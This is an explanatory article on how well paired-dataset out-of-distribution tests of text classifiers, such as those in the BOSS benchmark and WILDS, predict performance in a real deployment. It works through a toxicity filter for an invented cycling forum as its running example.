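# How well paired-dataset tests of text classifiers represent real deployment

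## What a paired-dataset test is and what ecological validity asks of it

A text classifier assigns each text one of a fixed set of labels, such as "spam" or "not spam". Developers train it on texts that people have already labelled, then test it by comparing its output with human labels on texts not used in training. They usually split one dataset at random, train on the larger part and test on the rest. Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, reviewed 200 language-processing and computer-vision papers from 2017 to 2021 and found that this was still the norm.

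The two parts of a random split share the same websites, years, annotators and quirks, so a high score shows only that the classifier works on data like its training data. Classifiers in use rarely receive such data, so many researchers run a paired-dataset test, in which they train on one existing dataset and test on another made for the same task. The test needs no new labels, but it is uncertain whether the result predicts how a classifier will perform in use. That depends on how the difference between the two datasets compares with the difference between the classifier's training data and the data it will receive in use.

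### From training to the reported drop

Researchers distinguish in-distribution (ID) data from out-of-distribution (OOD) data. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) defines ID test data as data from the same unknown process that generated the training data, and OOD test data as data from a shifted process. Evaluators can't observe this process directly, but they can usually find out where a dataset came from and how it was collected. In practice, then, ID data come from the same source as the training data and were collected in the same way, while OOD data differ in source or collection method.

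A team that wants to detect toxic comments might start with Civil Comments, a large public collection of comments from news sites. It sets aside a random tenth, trains a classifier on the rest, then tests it on the tenth and records the ID score. Next, it picks a second toxicity dataset, such as a collection of social network posts. This dataset may have its own labels ("hateful", "offensive", "neither"), so the team has to decide which count as toxic. It runs the same classifier on these posts, without retraining, and records the OOD score. If the classifier got 93% of the ID comments and 78% of the OOD posts right (invented figures), the team reports a drop of 15 points. Often it repeats the test with several models to see which has the smallest drop. In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark suite, BOSS, on this pattern, and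 toxicity detection is one of its five tasks.

The 15-point difference may have several causes, because the two datasets differ in several ways at once. Some of it may come from unfamiliar vocabulary and some from a different proportion of toxic posts. Some may also come from annotators who followed different instructions, in which case the classifier may have made no mistake.

### Three ways for two datasets to differ

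Write x for a text and y for its label. A dataset is a sample from a joint distribution p(x, y), which factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

Here p(x) is how often each text occurs, p(y) is how often each class occurs, and p(y|x) is the probability of each label for a given text. Each can change between training and testing.

- Covariate shift is a change in p(x) while p(y|x) stays the same. News readers write "the minister is a crook and a moron"; players in a game chat write "uninstall, you useless bot". Both are toxic under one and the same rule, but a classifier trained on the news comments has seen little that resembles the second.
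- Label shift is a change in p(y). "You are an idiot" is toxic on both of two sites, but one comment in ten is toxic on the first site and one in a hundred on the second.
- Concept shift is a change in p(y|x). "It doesn't run" is a complaint in a review of software and praise in a review of mascara.

The mascara example comes from Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*. They call this kind of change "label shift" and note that others call it "concept shift", but Li and colleagues use "label shift" for a change in p(y). A reader has to check which meaning is intended, because the two problems need different corrections. An evaluator can correct for changed class frequencies by re-weighting the test set, but re-weighting doesn't help when the annotators of the second dataset followed a different rule.

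The definitions also overlap. Suppose a mild insult appears in 20% of toxic comments and 2% of harmless ones on each of two sites. On the first site, 10% of all comments are toxic, so a comment containing the insult is toxic about 53% of the time. On the second, 1% are toxic, and the figure is about 9%. Both sites use the same labelling rule, but the probabilities differ because, by Bayes' rule, they depend on how common toxic comments are overall. It is therefore best to keep "concept shift" for a change in the rule itself, where the same text, read in full, should get a different label.

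Most real pairs of datasets mix these kinds of shift. Hupkes and colleagues call a simultaneous change in p(x) and p(y|x) a full shift, and they acknowledge that a change of domain in a classification task often alters the labels as well as the texts. Even so, researchers commonly assume that a change of domain is a covariate shift, and Li and colleagues treat the whole field of OOD evaluation as a study of covariate shift. This assumption affects how one interprets a drop in score. Under pure covariate shift, the correct label for a given text stays the same, so a lower score is a failure of the classifier. But if the same text has contradictory labels in the training and test data, Hupkes and colleagues point out that it is unclear what good generalisation would look like. They also found numerous studies in which researchers assumed that training and test data differed, without checking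 or citing anyone who had, and they label these cases "assumed shift".

### Natural texts, chosen pairs

*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* introduced the taxonomy now known as GenBench and used it to classify 619 experiments from 449 papers along five axes. One axis is the source of the shift, meaning how the training and test data came to differ. Hupkes and colleagues describe it by imagining a base distribution that covers all the data in an experiment, a property of each item (such as its length, its date or the site it came from), and a rule that uses that property to assign items to the training or test side. The sources of shift differ in how much of this setup the experimenter controls.

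In a naturally occurring shift, people produced both corpora for their own purposes, and the experimenter controls neither the texts nor the property that separates them. Most paired-dataset tests use shifts of this kind, such as those between datasets from different websites, periods or annotators. In a split of a natural corpus, the texts are real but the experimenter chooses how to divide them, for instance by putting all the long sentences in the test set. In a generated shift, one side is natural and the other is constructed to have particular features, such as sentences on which a known shortcut fails. In a fully generated dataset, the experimenter controls both the texts and how the two sides differ.

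The shift in a paired-dataset test is natural in the sense that people wrote the comments because they had something to say about an article or a film, and no program swapped their letters or replaced their words with synonyms. But "natural" is easily taken to mean also that models encounter the shift in deployment. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, presents OOD benchmarks as tests of robustness to the natural shifts that models encounter in the real world. Using real texts does not guarantee that. The difference between the two datasets is a shift only because the evaluator chose to pair them, so in this respect the shift is induced.

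Li and colleagues mention a typical pair for judging whether a film review is favourable: SST, with short texts by experts, and IMDB, with long reviews by ordinary viewers. Both are genuine, but a company whose classifier reads customer reviews may never see its texts change from short expert reviews to long amateur ones. It will instead see new products, new slang, a changed review form and perhaps a campaign of fake reviews. These changes make up its deployment shift, the difference between the training data and what arrives in use. The SST–IMDB pair may resemble that shift closely or hardly at all. In GenBench's terms, the property that separates the two corpora is also a combination of several. Length, expertise, website and date all change together, so the score doesn't show which of them hurt performance.

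### Where the term "ecological validity" comes from

Researchers who worry about this gap usually say that a test lacks ecological validity. The psychologist Egon Brunswik coined the term for something much narrower. In his account, observers cannot perceive most facts about the world directly and have to infer them from cues. *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience* gives the example of guessing someone's age. The ecological validity of a cue such as grey hair is its correlation with the person's true age, and "cue utilization" is its correlation with the observer's guess. Observers do well when they rely on the cues that are informative in that environment.

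This old sense fits text classifiers fairly well. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the Civil Comments test data, describes how toxicity models mistakenly link the names of frequently attacked groups, such as "gay" or "muslim", with toxicity. In Brunswik's terms, such a name was a cue with some validity in the training data, and the model learned to use it. On a site where members of those groups talk among themselves, the cue's validity may be close to zero.

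Today's usage comes from a different idea of Brunswik's, representative design. *Keep it real* recounts his view that psychologists apply a double standard, because they sample people in order to generalise to a population but pick the stimuli and tasks by hand. Paired-dataset tests show the same asymmetry. A second dataset of 50,000 posts is a large sample of posts but a sample of only one setting, so a confidence interval computed over the posts leaves out the uncertainty from having picked this dataset rather than another.

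Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems*, trace how later psychologists conflated the two ideas, until "ecological validity" became a loose term for resemblance to real life, which critics apply to stimuli, tasks, settings and results without defining it. They recount a dispute from the end of the nineteenth century over Edward Thorndike's studies of learning, in which he shut hungry cats in puzzle boxes. A critic named Mills objected that cats could not act naturally in such surroundings. Thorndike replied that Mills had called the boxes unnatural without naming a concrete fault in them. Holleman and colleagues side with Thorndike on this point. They argue that there is no "real world" in general, and that researchers should specify the context to which their results are supposed to apply. Likewise, calling a test set unrealistic is a weak objection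 unless the critic says which deployment it fails to match and in what respect.

### Ecological, external and construct validity

Construct validity, which is easy to confuse with ecological validity, is whether a measurement captures the property it is meant to capture. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) gives toxicity labels as an example of where this can fail, because the writer's dialect and the annotators' habits affect them. If annotators mark a dialect as rude, a classifier can match their labels perfectly and still not detect rudeness.

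In psychology, external validity is the degree to which a result holds for other people, tasks and situations. *Why External Validity Matters for Machine Learning Evaluation* (Liao, Taori and Schmidt, 2022) adapts the term to machine learning. It calls a dataset together with a metric a "learning problem", and defines external validity as the degree to which methods and findings generalise from one learning problem to another. By that definition, a paired-dataset test is almost by design a test of external validity, because it checks whether a score on one dataset holds on a second.

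Ecological validity is the degree to which a test's conditions and findings hold in the specific real setting that the test is meant to represent. Our toxicity team could show that its classifier transfers from news comments to the social network and to two other datasets, and still know little about how it would perform in the one place where the team intends to use it.

Scholars disagree on how to classify ecological validity. *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces* (de Vries, Bahdanau and Manning, 2020) treats it as a special case of external validity, and *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) lists it as a component of construct validity. *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance* (Truong, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for how closely test examples and conditions resemble real settings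 of use, and separates it from content validity, which is about covering the whole target domain. The classification matters less than the difference between test conditions resembling real use and findings holding up in real use, since a test can have one without the other. For example, five classifiers may rank in the right order on a test set that looks nothing like the forum. Results can also mislead when the test posts come from the forum itself, if outsiders labelled them by a rule that the moderators do not follow.

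### How the idea entered language research

De Vries and colleagues applied the argument to systems that people operate through language, such as voice assistants or programs that answer questions about a database. In their ideal procedure, researchers first identify a group of users who would benefit from such a system for some task. They then record these users working with a simulated system controlled by a hidden person, and train a model on the recordings. Finally, they have people from the same group use the model and measure those users' satisfaction. De Vries and colleagues also list five common departures from this ideal: synthetic language, artificial tasks, data from people who are not prospective users, scripts that lead participants to use particular words, and interfaces that allow only one question.

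Their best example concerns the third of these. The VQA dataset contains more than 750,000 questions about images, and its creators were partly motivated by the needs of visually impaired people. But the questions came from sighted crowd workers who were told to stump a "smart robot". A later project, VizWiz, gathered photographs and questions from blind people. These questions were conversational and sometimes incomplete, nearly always began with "what", and in 21% of cases required reading text in the picture. Many could not be answered because the photograph was too poor or missed its subject. The VizWiz researchers reported that the VQA models of the time struggled on their data, especially when they had to read text. This was also a paired-dataset test, with natural data on both sides. It was informative about practice because the second dataset came from the people the system was meant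 to serve.

Only part of the ideal procedure applies to classifiers. A forum's posts exist before anyone installs a toxicity filter, so no hidden human needs to simulate the machine. The advice from de Vries and colleagues about data still applies. Because ecologically valid data are expensive, they suggest using them first for evaluation, where a small amount is enough, while training continues on large datasets of lower validity. They also allow that artificial tasks can be useful for trying out new ideas about learning, but they object to small improvements on such tasks, which may never reach an application.

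Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for large language models, from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Constructed tasks, such as questions about the beliefs of characters in an invented conversation, appeared in 40.7%, and 28.5% used only constructed tasks. Only 31.2% of the articles compared their results with a more realistic setting. These figures depend on the reviewers' judgement. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.52, which is moderate. The review also covers benchmarks in general, most of them for skills such as reasoning and coding, and gives no separate figure for paired-dataset tests of classifiers. The texts in such tests are probably more realistic, since real people wrote them, but there is no obvious reason to expect that these tests are compared with a more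 realistic setting more often.

### A classifier for a discussion forum

Following Holleman and colleagues' advice means writing down the target context. Truong and colleagues did something similar when they worked with school social workers to fill in an eight-field form before generating any test data. For a text classifier, six fields cover most of what can go wrong.

Suppose the toxicity team plans to use its Civil Comments classifier on an invented but ordinary discussion forum about cycling and city traffic. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) gives the training data's source, period and annotation method, and Borkan and colleagues give the definition of toxicity.

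| Field | Civil Comments (training) | The forum (deployment) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of texts | Around 2 million comments from independent English-language news sites | Every post and reply on one public forum |
| Period | 2015 to 2017 | 2026 onwards, as posts arrive |
| Users | News readers who chose to comment | Registered members, many of whom know each other |
| Prevalence (share of toxic texts) | Depends on how many annotators must agree | Moderators guess 2 posts in 100; nobody has counted |
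| Labelling policy | Toxic means "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" enough to make someone want to leave; up to ten annotators for most comments | Personal attacks and slurs break the rules, swearing does not; one moderator decides |
| Action taken on a flag | None; researchers study the scores | The software hides the post until a moderator has read it |

The prevalence entry gives the "true" share of toxic comments in the training data, which depends partly on the cut-off the team chooses. Civil Comments records the proportion of annotators who found a comment toxic, and whoever uses the data must turn that proportion into a yes or a no. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* labels a comment toxic if a majority of annotators did. A comment that four out of ten annotators called toxic is therefore labeled non-toxic, but would be labeled toxic with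 a 30% cut-off.

Differences in the table's source, period and user fields change which texts occur, which produces covariate shift, such as cyclists' jargon, in-jokes between members, and topics that did not exist in 2017. A difference in prevalence is label shift. A difference in labelling policy is concept shift, and the table already contains an example: an annotator may well find "that junction is a bloody disgrace" rude, while the forum's rules permit it. A second dataset from a social network might reproduce the covariate shift, the label and concept shifts, or none of them in the right direction.

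The action taken on a flag decides which errors count, even though it is not a property of the data. Hutchinson and colleagues note that applications often use a threshold to turn a model's scores into actions. If every score on forum posts came out 0.2 too high, a moderators' reading queue sorted by score would stay in the same order, and nobody would notice. If the forum automatically hid posts above a fixed threshold, the same error would hide some posts that broke no rule.

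## Choosing which datasets to pair

The result of a paired-dataset test depends heavily on which second dataset a team picks. Yuan and colleagues trained one model on Civil Comments and tested it on seven other toxicity datasets. The model scored 87% on Civil Comments and between 57% and 85% on the others, so a team could report a drop of 2 points or 30 points for the same classifier.

### Popular and convenient pairs

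Researchers have mostly paired well-known datasets that happened to share a task. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) tested whether pretrained models, which learn from large amounts of general text before being trained for a task, cope better with unfamiliar data than older models do. To "induce a distribution shift", they looked for datasets that either carried metadata for splitting them or had a similar partner from a different source. For sentiment analysis, which means telling favourable texts from unfavourable ones, they paired IMDb with SST-2, the two-class version of SST.

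Hendrycks and colleagues trained classifiers on SST-2 and tested them on IMDb. The accuracy of RoBERTa, a pretrained model, fell from 95.6% on SST-2 to 92.8% on IMDb, while that of an LSTM, an older kind of network, fell from 87.5% to 78.0%. When they trained on IMDb and tested on SST-2 instead, RoBERTa lost 3.4 points and the LSTM lost 26.3. A pair of datasets therefore gives two different tests, and a small drop in one direction doesn't guarantee a small drop in the other.

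Hendrycks and colleagues avoided adversarial examples, which are texts altered or written to make a model fail. They considered such texts often disconnected from real-world performance and called their own setting more realistic. The reviews were genuine, but the researchers paired datasets according to what was available, and nobody compared the resulting shifts with those in the text a deployed classifier had received.

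*GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to eight tasks. It kept the training data of GLUE, a widely used collection of language-understanding tasks, and added 15 OOD datasets, most of them popular datasets from other domains with the same labels. For example, a model trained on SST-2 had to classify reviews from IMDb, Yelp, Amazon and the online shop Flipkart. The best model's average score across the eight tasks fell from 89.2 on GLUE to 74.6 on the OOD datasets. In sentiment analysis, however, it scored 94.7% on the OOD datasets, while human annotators scored 92.4% on samples from them. Six other models also beat the annotators, so these sentiment pairs leave little room for a better model to score higher.

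Yuan and colleagues list 25 earlier studies of out-of-distribution (OOD) robustness, nine of which tested sentiment analysis. Eight of the nine used SST or SST-2, and eight used IMDb or an altered version of it. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the shifts in earlier work were commonly too easy for an accurate evaluation. They also criticised GLUE-X for choosing datasets mainly by popularity.

### The BOSS protocol, step by step

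Yuan and colleagues built BOSS to replace these habits with a procedure. In their code repository, *ood nlp*, they list three principles: a model should learn enough from the in-distribution dataset to handle the task, the datasets for a task should come from diverse distributions, and the shifts should be challenging.

1. Gather candidates. There were seven: Amazon and DSC (product reviews), IMDb and SST (film reviews), Yelp (reviews of restaurants and other businesses), SemEval (tweets) and DynaSent (sentences meant to be difficult). To get three classes from Amazon's and Yelp's star ratings, Yuan and colleagues kept reviews with 1, 3 or 5 stars and threw away those with 2 or 4. They thinned out SST's finer scores in the same way. DSC and IMDb have only two classes.
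2. Choose a large and diverse ID dataset. They took Amazon, which covers 29 kinds of product. So that a few kinds would not dominate, they cut the large categories to 20,000 reviews each, and they then drew 10,000 training reviews per class.
3. Allow one dataset per text source. DSC also consists of Amazon reviews, and IMDb and SST both consist of film reviews, so at most one of those two could stay. SST did.
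4. Discard near neighbours. Yuan and colleagues used SimCSE, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. From these they computed a similarity score for each pair of datasets, with 100 for a dataset compared with itself.
5. Prefer the datasets with the largest drop. They trained a T5, another pretrained model, on Amazon and tested it on the candidates. It scored 90.94 on Amazon, 89.25 on Yelp, 75.16 on SST, 49.90 on SemEval and 47.38 on DynaSent. Yelp is not in the final suite, which pairs Amazon with the other three.

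(The captions of the tables name T5-large, while the text describes the same scores as those of T5-base, so the size of the model is uncertain.)

For toxicity, Yuan and colleagues chose Civil Comments as the in-distribution dataset. It was by far the largest candidate and covered six subtypes of toxicity and 24 kinds of targeted identity. They found no adversarial dataset for the task, so they made one, AdvCivil, from Civil Comments. The table lists the possible partners from easiest to hardest.

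| Dataset | Texts | Similarity to Civil Comments | Model's accuracy | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLID | Tweets | 76.2 | 85.0 | Dropped: too similar |
| Hate Speech | Posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum | 66.9 | 80.4 | Dropped: least challenging of the last four |
| HSOL | Tweets containing words from a list | 51.0 | 76.0 | Dropped: same source as Implicit Hate |
| AbuseAnalyzer | Posts from the social network Gab | 79.6 | 74.4 | Dropped: too similar |
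| ToxiGen | Texts generated by the language model GPT-3 | 62.1 | 68.8 | Kept |
| Implicit Hate | Tweets, many of them hateful without obvious keywords | 69.1 | 63.8 | Kept |
| AdvCivil | Civil Comments with typos and distracting sentences added | 95.2 | 57.5 | Kept |

Yuan and colleagues kept the three datasets with the lowest scores. Step 5 only partly explains this, because a preference for difficult datasets also influenced earlier steps. HSOL and Implicit Hate both consist of tweets, and the researchers favoured Implicit Hate because its toxicity is harder to spot. They also waived the similarity rule for AdvCivil, arguing that a dataset made from Civil Comments is bound to resemble it.

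They made the same exception in natural language inference, where a model decides whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With MNLI as the ID dataset, they dropped SNLI (similarity to MNLI of 47.4) and CB (68.1) but kept WANLI (85.2) because its makers had built it from MNLI. Here too, the suite contains the three datasets on which the model scored worst.

These exceptions make sense if the aim is a difficult benchmark, but they mean that BOSS mixes tests on texts from distant sources with tests on texts that are close to the training data but were deliberately made harder. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes BOSS as using SimCSE to build "maximally challenging" splits. That description fits the outcome, but SimCSE only screened out similar datasets, and difficulty was measured by the drop in accuracy.

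### What the selection does to the average

The obvious way to summarize such a suite in one number is to average its OOD scores. For sentiment, the three chosen datasets average 57.5, and including Yelp raises the average to 65.4. Leaving Yelp out therefore increases the apparent drop from 25.5 points to 33.5, although the classifier is the same.

This selection effect is easy to calculate for any suite. If n datasets were eligible and the evaluator kept k of them, then

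selection effect = (n − k)/n × (mean score on omitted datasets − mean score on kept datasets)

For sentiment, that is 1/4 × (89.25 − 57.48) = 7.94. The effect grows with the share of candidates left out and with how much easier they were. The next table applies the formula to BOSS's three classification tasks. A candidate counts as eligible if it has the same number of classes as the ID dataset.

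| Task | ID score | Mean of the chosen three | Mean of all eligible | Selection effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (4 eligible) | 90.94 | 57.48 | 65.42 | 7.94 |
| Toxicity (7 eligible) | 87.15 | 63.36 | 72.27 | 8.91 |
| Language inference (5 eligible) | 89.40 | 45.52 | 57.46 | 11.94 |

In the last step for toxicity, Yuan and colleagues discarded Hate Speech because its drop was small. This left AdvCivil, Implicit Hate and ToxiGen, and lowered the average from 67.6 to 63.4. That step accounts for about 4 of the 9 points, and the earlier choices account for the rest. Small differences between these toxicity figures deserve little weight, because another table in the same paper lists the fine-tuned model's score on AdvCivil as 50.7 instead of 57.5.

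The number of classes matters because it changes how hard the task is. In BOSS, the sentiment model chooses between negative, neutral and positive, while IMDb and DSC contain no neutral reviews. A classifier that gets 95% of clearly positive and clearly negative reviews right, but only 80% of neutral ones, would score 90% on a three-class test with equal numbers of each. Without the neutral reviews, it would score 95% on texts from the same source. Actual scores on SST give an indication of the size of this effect. RoBERTa, trained on IMDb, scored 91.0% on the two-class version in Hendrycks and colleagues' test, whereas the T5 trained on Amazon scored 75.2% on the three-class version in BOSS. The models and training data also differ, so neutral reviews can't explain the whole gap. Averaging two-class and three-class scores would mix the effect of the source with the effect of the label set,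 and would probably make the selection effect for sentiment look larger than it is.

The 65.4 figure is an average over four datasets that turned up in a search and that other researchers had made for their own reasons, so it is not necessarily the true accuracy on unfamiliar reviews. If the search had found three more collections of restaurant reviews, the average would have been higher.

### Adversarial and machine-made texts

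The three classification tasks in BOSS have nine OOD datasets in total. In five of them, at least some of the texts were generated by a language model or created to fool one.

- DynaSent combines difficult sentences from existing collections with adversarial ones that people produced with the help of a model, according to *Evaluating the Generalization Ability of Quantized LLMs* (2024), which reuses BOSS.
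- AdvCivil is the output of a program that inserted typos and distracting sentences into real comments. Three annotators then removed items that had stopped making sense or no longer fitted their label, and 823 remain.
- ToxiGen consists of texts by GPT-3 about 13 minority groups, with toxicity that is subtle or implied.
- ANLI comes from annotators who acted as adversaries. As *Adversarial NLI* (2019) explains, they looked for examples that the model would get wrong but another person would get right.
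- WANLI is the joint work of crowd workers and a language model.

Other researchers' summaries of the suite can obscure these facts. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) attributes the shifts in GLUE-X and BOSS to differences in where the data were collected, which is true of SemEval's tweets but not of AdvCivil, which has the same source as its training data. *Robustness in Large Language Models* places BOSS among tests of natural shifts and, in the same list, describes DynaSent as a product of adversarial methods.

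In GenBench's terms, a pair such as Civil Comments and AdvCivil is a generated shift, because the experimenter constructed one side of it. Similar shifts can also occur in practice. For example, a forum member who has had a post hidden may write "id1ot" next time. AdvCivil is thus the opposite of the SST–IMDb pair. Its texts are artificial, but a deployed classifier may well receive similar ones, depending on how many members try to evade the filter.

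Artificial texts are also not the main reason for BOSS's low scores. The model averages 54.6 on the five datasets above and 56.5 on the other four (SemEval, SST, Implicit Hate and ContractNLI, a set of legal contracts). The comparison is rough because it mixes two-class and three-class tasks, but it suggests that selecting for difficulty produced hard datasets both with and without artificial texts.

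### Why researchers want hard pairs

One advantage of hard pairs is that their labels already exist, so a test needs only computation. Yang and colleagues used more than 10,000 hours on graphics processors for GLUE-X, but a team with one classifier and three test sets will need very little computing time. Labelling a few thousand forum posts, by contrast, would take moderators weeks.

Such a test is also repeatable, because anyone can download the same files to check a published score or add a new model to an old comparison. Posts from a live forum are often private, and they change from year to year.

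Hard pairs also take longer to saturate, which happens when scores get so high that they no longer separate good models from better ones. Suppose a new training method recovers half of what a classifier loses when it moves from Amazon to another dataset. The gain would be almost 22 points on DynaSent but only 0.8 on Yelp, which an evaluator could mistake for noise. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) describes saturation in standard benchmarks, where unreliable and biased systems score so highly that researchers with better systems can hardly demonstrate an improvement.

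Finally, hard pairs can expose weaknesses that don't show up on easy ones. A toxicity classifier that has learned to look for slurs will do well on datasets full of slurs but miss many of the hateful tweets in Implicit Hate, a weakness its developers might never have found by testing on OLID. More oddly, models with higher accuracy on Civil Comments tended to do worse on AdvCivil.

But difficulty alone does not guarantee such discoveries. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) ranked popular question-answering models by their OOD scores and by their dependence on known shortcuts. The datasets used for OOD evaluation differed vastly in how well they uncovered shortcuts, and many shortcuts worked in both the training and the test data. The same could happen with toxicity. If two websites both contain many attacks on Muslims, a classifier that treats the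 word "muslim" as a sign of toxicity may transfer well from one to the other, and this fault will raise its score on the paired-dataset test.

### Why the average is not a forecast

Yuan and colleagues cite Bowman and Dahl, who argue that adversarial test sets ensure low scores for current models while obscuring the abilities that a benchmark should measure. Bowman and Dahl instead recommend better design, more reliable annotation, larger datasets and more care with social bias. Their objection applies to the idea that a lower score is automatically more accurate, but it does not rule out using hard pairs. It also has less force against SemEval, which uses ordinary tweets, than against ANLI.

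One reason an average over hard pairs is a poor forecast of performance in deployment is that the evaluator picked the datasets by looking at the outcome. Similarly, averaging a commuter's journey times from the three slowest days of the month would overestimate the usual journey time, even though each recorded time is correct.

The weights are arbitrary too. If a deployment mixes several kinds of text, its expected accuracy is

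A = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ

where each a is the accuracy on one kind of text and each w is that kind's share of what arrives. A plain average over three datasets gives each a weight of one third. Suppose that 1 forum post in 100 contains disguised spellings, that the classifier gets 57% of those right, and that it gets 85% of all other posts right. Its overall accuracy is then 84.7%. Counting disguised spellings as a third of the posts would put it at 75.7%. The forum's owners may still care a great deal about that 1%, but they should look at it separately.

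Choosing pairs with large drops can also favour faulty comparisons, because part of a drop may come from a difference in labelling rules. The annotators of Implicit Hate sorted tweets into "not hate", "implicit hate" and "explicit hate", whereas those of Civil Comments judged toxicity. A tweet that calls a footballer a useless clown is arguably toxic but not hateful, so a classifier trained on Civil Comments would be right to flag it by its training labels but would be marked wrong when tested on Implicit Hate. All else being equal, pairs with more of these contradictions have larger drops and are therefore more likely to be chosen.

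Difficulty also depends on the model. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) raises this concern about datasets built against a particular model. It also applies, though less strongly, to suites of existing datasets chosen using one model's scores. The T5 scored 57.5 on AdvCivil, but OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, which Yuan and colleagues had not trained on Civil Comments, scored 80.6. Choosing with gpt-3.5-turbo might have led to a suite with different datasets.

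The classifier could do worse on the forum than on any of the toxicity datasets in BOSS, so its average of 63% on the hardest ones can't be treated as a worst case. None of those datasets consists of posts by cyclists who have known each other for ten years, and none follows the forum's rule that swearing is allowed.

### Matching the pair to the purpose

Hard pairs are a good choice for comparing models or training methods because they leave room for differences to show. The evaluator should report the score on each dataset separately, next to the ID score, since an average can hide that a method helps on tweets but hurts on film reviews. It's also safer to use a model outside the comparison to choose the datasets.

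A team worried about a particular weakness needs a dataset built around that weakness. For the forum, AdvCivil would show whether disguised spellings get past the filter, and Implicit Hate or ToxiGen would show whether hostility without slurs does. AdvCivil's comments come from the training source, so the website, period and users stay the same, and most of the drop in performance should come from the alterations. Such a test covers only one weakness, and the team still has to find out how often such posts occur.

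Very distant pairs suit a different task, which is recognising texts the classifier was never meant to judge. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) pairs Civil Comments with school mathematics problems and programming exercises, as well as with film reviews and ToxiGen. Pairing comments with mathematics problems tests whether the system can detect input that it shouldn't score for toxicity, but doesn't measure its accuracy on forum posts.

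To estimate performance in deployment, the team should choose the partner dataset that most resembles the forum in source, period, users, prevalence and labelling policy, and should choose it before seeing any scores. This can reverse the decisions Yuan and colleagues made for BOSS. They discarded OLID and AbuseAnalyzer for resembling Civil Comments too closely, but if the forum's posts also resemble Civil Comments, one of those may be the better stand-in. They discarded Hate Speech as too easy, but it is the only candidate made of forum posts, although they come from a white supremacist forum and the team's forum is about cycling. If no candidate is a convincing match, the team can report the scores on all seven, which range from 57% to 85%, and state that the score on the forum could fall anywhere in that range or outside it.

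## Splitting one source or collecting a new test set

An evaluator who finds no suitable second dataset can split a single dataset so that the test texts differ from the training texts in a way the classifier will also face in use, such as coming from a later date or from new users. Another option is to collect new texts and label them with the same classes. Both methods let the evaluator choose at least some of the differences between training and test data, whereas someone who pairs two existing datasets has to accept every difference between them.

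### Splits by user and by group

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a collection of ten datasets, each with a fixed split meant to imitate a shift that occurs in practice. Two contain ordinary text (product reviews and online comments), and the others contain images, molecules or program code. With help from experts in each field, Koh and colleagues asked whether the two sides of a split could plausibly be the training data and deployment data for the same task. Training on a few hospitals and testing on another meets this standard, because developers hope to sell medical models to hospitals that supplied no data. But it rules out training a pedestrian detector on daytime photographs and testing it at night, because any sensible developer would include night photographs in the training data. By this standard, they considered many shifts made by combining separate datasets too drastic,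 although all their examples were image datasets.

In their notation, every item belongs to a domain d, such as a hospital or a reviewer, and each domain has its own distribution P_d. Training and test data are mixtures of these domains with different weights q:

P_train = Σ q_d(train) P_d and P_test = Σ q_d(test) P_d

If none of the test domains appear in training, the task is domain generalisation, as when the test data come from a new hospital. If every test domain also appears in training but in a different proportion, Koh and colleagues call this subpopulation shift.

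In the Amazon task, a classifier reads a product review and predicts how many stars, from one to five, the reviewer gave. Each reviewer is a domain, and none of the reviewers in the test set appear in the training set, which imitates the steady arrival of new customers. Koh and colleagues computed the accuracy for each reviewer and reported the 10th percentile, which the classifier matches or exceeds for nine reviewers in ten. Average accuracy was 71.9%, and the 10th percentile was 53.8%.

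Koh and colleagues got similar results for reviewers whom the model had already seen in training, so this gap of 18 points mostly reflects differences in accuracy between reviewers rather than a drop in accuracy on new ones. Some of the gap is also due to chance. If the true accuracy were 71.9% for every reviewer and each had 75 test reviews (an invented number), the 10th percentile would still be only about 65%, because some reviewers would have unlucky samples.

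The other text task uses Civil Comments, the training data in our running example. Koh and colleagues randomly assigned whole articles to the training or test side, so the test comments are ID data, with the same source, period and annotators as the training comments. The shift comes from evaluating small groups within the test data. Each of the 16 overlapping groups combines a mention of one of eight identities (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black, White) with one of the two labels, toxic or harmless. The score is the accuracy on the worst group. The groups are split by label because a classifier could be equally accurate for two identities while flagging harmless comments about one and missing attacks on the other.

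DistilBERT, a small pretrained model, classified 92.2% of all test comments correctly but only 56.0% in the worst group. When Koh and colleagues gave toxic comments as much weight in training as harmless ones, accuracy in the worst group rose to 69.2%, while average accuracy fell to 89.8%. Models trained with a related method still correctly classified 92.6% of harmless comments that mentioned Christians but only 72.2% of those that mentioned Black people.

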